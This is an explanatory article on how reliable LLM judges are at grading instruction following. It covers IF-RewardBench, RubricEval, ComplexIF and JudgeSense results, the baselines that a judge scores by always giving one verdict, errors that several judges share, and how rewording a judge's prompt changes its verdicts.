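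The two annotators initially agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. In a later round, annotators agreed with the final labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Some of the increase in kappa came from lower chance agreement, which the formula for kappa puts at about 76% in the first round and 62% in the second. Chance agreement probably fell because the researchers had dropped many answers in between. At 62% chance agreement, the first round's 92% would have given a kappa of 0.79. The later annotators could also see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so their agreement wasn't independent.

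### When one answer beats another

The benchmark then turns these verdicts into preferences. Let j be 1 if an answer meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Answer v beats answer u if

- j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and
- j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one constraint

Economists call this Pareto dominance. Here are three possible answers to the museum-guide prompt, all of which mention the Moon:

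| Answer | Speaks as a guide | Three bullets | Cause before effect | Ends with a question | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

A beats B because it meets every constraint that B meets and also gets the order right. A and C each meet a constraint that the other breaks, so neither beats the other. The same is true of B and C. C meets more constraints overall, but only B has the right number of bullets. The only preference among the three is therefore A over B, and a judge gets full marks for ranking A above B, wherever it puts C.

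Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether an extra bullet is worse than a missing question. But a developer may need that kind of decision, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

Human reviewers also checked the resulting pairs and kept 71.2% of them, about 9,100. They removed pairs in which both answers broke a constraint but the supposed winner broke it more badly. They also removed pairs in which the losing answer was better written, so IF-RewardBench mostly doesn't test whether a judge will prefer a polished answer that disobeys the instructions. LLMBar was designed to collect such pairs, which makes the two benchmarks complementary.

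### A judge that always says "met"

IF-RewardBench tests 22 judges, all from 2025 or earlier. In one task, the judge receives an answer with a checklist of constraints and gives a verdict on each one. In the other, it compares two answers without a checklist. Kendall's τ measures how well the resulting rankings match the human preferences. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

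The table also gives two F1 scores for the checklist verdicts, one for finding met constraints and one for finding broken ones. The last two rows show calculated scores for judges that always give the same verdict.

| Judge | F1, met | F1, broken | τ with checklist | τ by direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
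| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | | | | 0.133 |
| Always "met" | 0.85 | 0 | | |
| Always "broken" | 0 | 0.41 | | |

The first column makes all the judges look good. Qwen3-32B's 0.853 seems close to the human score of 0.923, but 74.6% of the constraints are met, so a judge that always answers "met" is right 74.6% of the time and finds every met constraint. Its F1 is

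2 × 0.746 × 1 / (0.746 + 1) ≈ 0.85

A judge that always answers "met" does as well as Qwen3-32B without reading anything, though its exact score could differ slightly because the benchmark averages F1 over examples. The problem gets worse as models improve. If answers met 90% of their constraints, this judge would score 0.95.

F1 for broken constraints is more informative, but always answering "broken" still scores 0.41, higher than the scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Even Gemini-3-Pro scores only 0.681. If its misses and false alarms are about equally common, it overlooks nearly a third of the broken constraints. A developer who uses it to catch bad replies would miss many of them.

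People scored only 0.744, so they had trouble with these constraints too. Their score came from the full labelling procedure, with annotators and inspectors, while each model worked alone. A single person could well score lower, so Gemini-3-Pro's score may be closer to an individual grader's than the table suggests.

Skywork-Reward-V2 scored highest of the eight dedicated reward models on direct comparison, but its score was only 0.133, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order. The same model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, according to *Skill-RM* (2026). A good score on general preferences is therefore poor evidence that a reward model can rank answers by how well they follow instructions.

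### The hardest constraints to judge

Judges had the most trouble with constraints on style and situation, which also had the largest gaps between judges and people. The "situation" category covers personas and imagined settings, such as the museum guide's. IF-RewardBench suggests that a yes-or-no verdict may be too crude for style and situation constraints. Constraints on numbers and formats were easier to judge, but a program can often check those.

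Judges also did worse on ordered steps and conditions than on single constraints or constraints that apply together. On the museum prompt, they are therefore more likely to misgrade "cause before effect" and the rule about the Moon than the bullet count. Judges generally did worse with more constraints, in conversations of four or more turns, and on stronger models' answers, which tend to differ less from one another.

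### Conflicts with the system prompt

Without a checklist, most judges also scored lower when there was a system prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.397 on single requests to 0.208 with system prompts. The researchers see this as a general weakness with system prompts, but most of the drop seems to come from a small group of instructions.

That group is 50 instructions taken from IHEval, in which the user often contradicts the system prompt. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. GPT-5-mini chose the answer that followed the user's request. On this group, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474 and GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, so they usually ranked the answers in the wrong order. If the average weights all 247 system-prompt instructions equally, DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the other 197 is about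 0.38, close to its score on single requests. The same calculation gives Gemini-3-Flash 0.57, compared with 0.589 on single requests.

The judge's instructions are partly to blame, because they tell it to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" and don't mention that the system prompt takes priority. A human grader with the same instructions might make the same choice. Testers who want judges to give the system prompt priority should state that in the judge's instructions.

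### Whether a checklist helps

Every general model that did both tasks ranked answers better with a checklist than by direct comparison, although people had corrected the checklists first. The advantage mostly disappeared when judges had to pick one good answer. IF-RewardBench tested this by having 15 judges choose the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. GPT-5-mini's choices met 83.8% of the instructions' constraints with a checklist and 85.7% by direct comparison. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 85.1% and 85.4%. A checklist gives the same score to all answers that seem to meet the same number of constraints, so it often can't separate the best ones.

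In these tests, the judge received the whole checklist at once. *RubricEval* found that judges were more accurate when given one criterion at a time, but the benchmark's design favours that result. Four models first graded whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same four models then graded those criteria one at a time, and if they all agreed, their verdict became the correct label in the benchmark's Easy set. The labels in that set therefore come from one-at-a-time grading, and they cover only criteria on which whole-checklist grades had differed.

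RubricEval's results are still useful for comparing judges. RubricEval uses balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that always answers "met" scores 50%. On the Hard set, where the four models still disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-4o 56.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. The grader used in AdvancedIF, o3-mini, scored 87.2% on the Easy set and 70.2% on the Hard set.

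The top scores should be read with some caution because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 settled the Hard labels, and o3 tends to agree with itself. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them. A perfect judge might therefore score only about 85%, and the difference between o3 and Gemini-3-Pro may not mean much.

### Newer judges and shared mistakes

More reasoning and majority voting across repeated runs can improve a judge. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its checklist τ from 0.422 to 0.284, while taking the majority of five runs raised it to 0.484. Voting helped Qwen3-32B much less, raising its τ from 0.285 to at most 0.298.

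*Skill-RM* instead gives the judge a written grading procedure and tools for checking particular constraints. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on IF-RewardBench's direct comparisons from 0.411 to 0.524, slightly above Gemini-3-Flash's. The gain was much smaller when the same system provided rewards for training another model. That model averaged 45.9 on IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF, compared with 44.7 for a model trained with an earlier method.

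*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent judges on 5,003 criteria that people had already graded. The criteria cover topics such as essays, medical advice and chemistry answers, so they test rubric grading in general. On two sets of yes-or-no criteria, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time.

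The three judges did worse on criteria with several levels. On HelpSteer2, a set of graded chatbot replies, they chose exactly the human level 39% to 55% of the time, while always giving the same level would have been right 60% of the time. As with always answering "met", a judge can score well by giving the same answer every time, so an accuracy figure needs a baseline next to it.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On all seven sets with graded levels, they agreed with one another more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only probabilities. On the answers that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models repeated its mistake 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these mistakes too.

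Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the human raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions while the judges read new versions of the rubrics. The raters may also share unwritten habits. The judges were stricter than the raters on most of the sets. Whatever the cause, agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it looks, and adding more judges won't fix an error they all share.

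### Three judges, the same answers

*ComplexIF* shows how much the choice of judge affects a benchmark's scores. Three judges graded the same saved answers from 14 models on the benchmark's rubric split. The table gives task-level pass rates in percent for some of those models.

| Model that wrote the answers | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
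| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |

On average, a model's score was 7.1 points higher under its most lenient judge than under its strictest. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 or more. GPT-OSS 120B scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it raised the scores of some unrelated weak models by similar amounts, so this probably isn't bias towards its own answers.

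The judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the criteria that needed a judge, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because most criteria pass. These figures imply that when one judge fails a criterion, another judge also fails it only about 60% of the time. Since one failed criterion fails the whole task, these small disagreements add up to a gap of several points.

Stable rankings are enough for choosing between models that clearly differ in quality, as long as one judge grades them all. All three judges score Gemini 3.5 Flash above Qwen3.5 4B, so the museum could use any of them to choose between the two. Stable rankings are less helpful for choosing between models of similar quality. Claude Opus 4.6 scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 scores it 3.6 points below. A correlation of 0.97 across models whose average scores range from 53% to 76.5% doesn't mean that a judge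 can rank two versions of the same product.

Other decisions depend on the score itself. If the museum required a pass rate of at least 70%, Gemini 3.5 Flash would qualify under one judge and fail under the other two. Comparing scores from two papers that used different judges is risky for the same reason. *ComplexIF* compares the judges only with one another, so it doesn't show which judge is most accurate. To set a threshold, the museum would need people to grade a sample of the answers and check how far the judge's scores are from theirs.

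Averaging can't cancel out a judge's mistakes when each verdict matters individually, such as when the judge decides whether to block a reply before a visitor sees it. For this job, the museum should check how many broken constraints the judge catches and how many good replies it blocks, and use a program to count the bullets.

### Rewording the judge's own prompt

A judge also works from a prompt, so rewording its instructions can change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. One such pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both of which require a yes or no.

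Each judge saw each version twice. The researchers could therefore subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings:

effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on a repeat

For example, Claude Haiku gave the same 1-to-5 rating of a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same, but only 79.2% of the time when it changed. The effect was about −21 points. These are the averages over judges that were reasonably consistent on repeats:

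| What the judge had to do | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 |
| Pick the response that people preferred | −4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | −3.4 |

Any change in rating counts as a disagreement, even from 3 to 4, which partly explains the large effect on coherence. But the effect on coherence was still the largest when the researchers reduced the scale to two levels. This is a good reason to use yes-or-no criteria where they fit, although 5.7 points is enough to affect many verdicts.

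The researchers left out judges that often gave inconsistent ratings when nothing had changed, because the subtraction can make such judges look stable. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a coherence effect of only −5.4 points, but it gave the same rating just 67.0% of the time when nothing had changed. The researchers also had no independent check that the two versions of the instructions mean the same thing, so some of the effect could come from small differences in meaning.

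*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. Two judges compared answers to ten questions, with 20 runs for each of two prompts. Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. One of the prompts also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference.

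Some changes to a judge's prompt are improvements, such as the rules Zeng and colleagues added for GPT-4, which told the judge what to prioritize. Making the text clearer may not help in the same way. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote rubrics to make them clearer without using any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but not more with people. A tester who rewrites a judge's prompt therefore has to compare the new verdicts with human ones to see whether they have improved.
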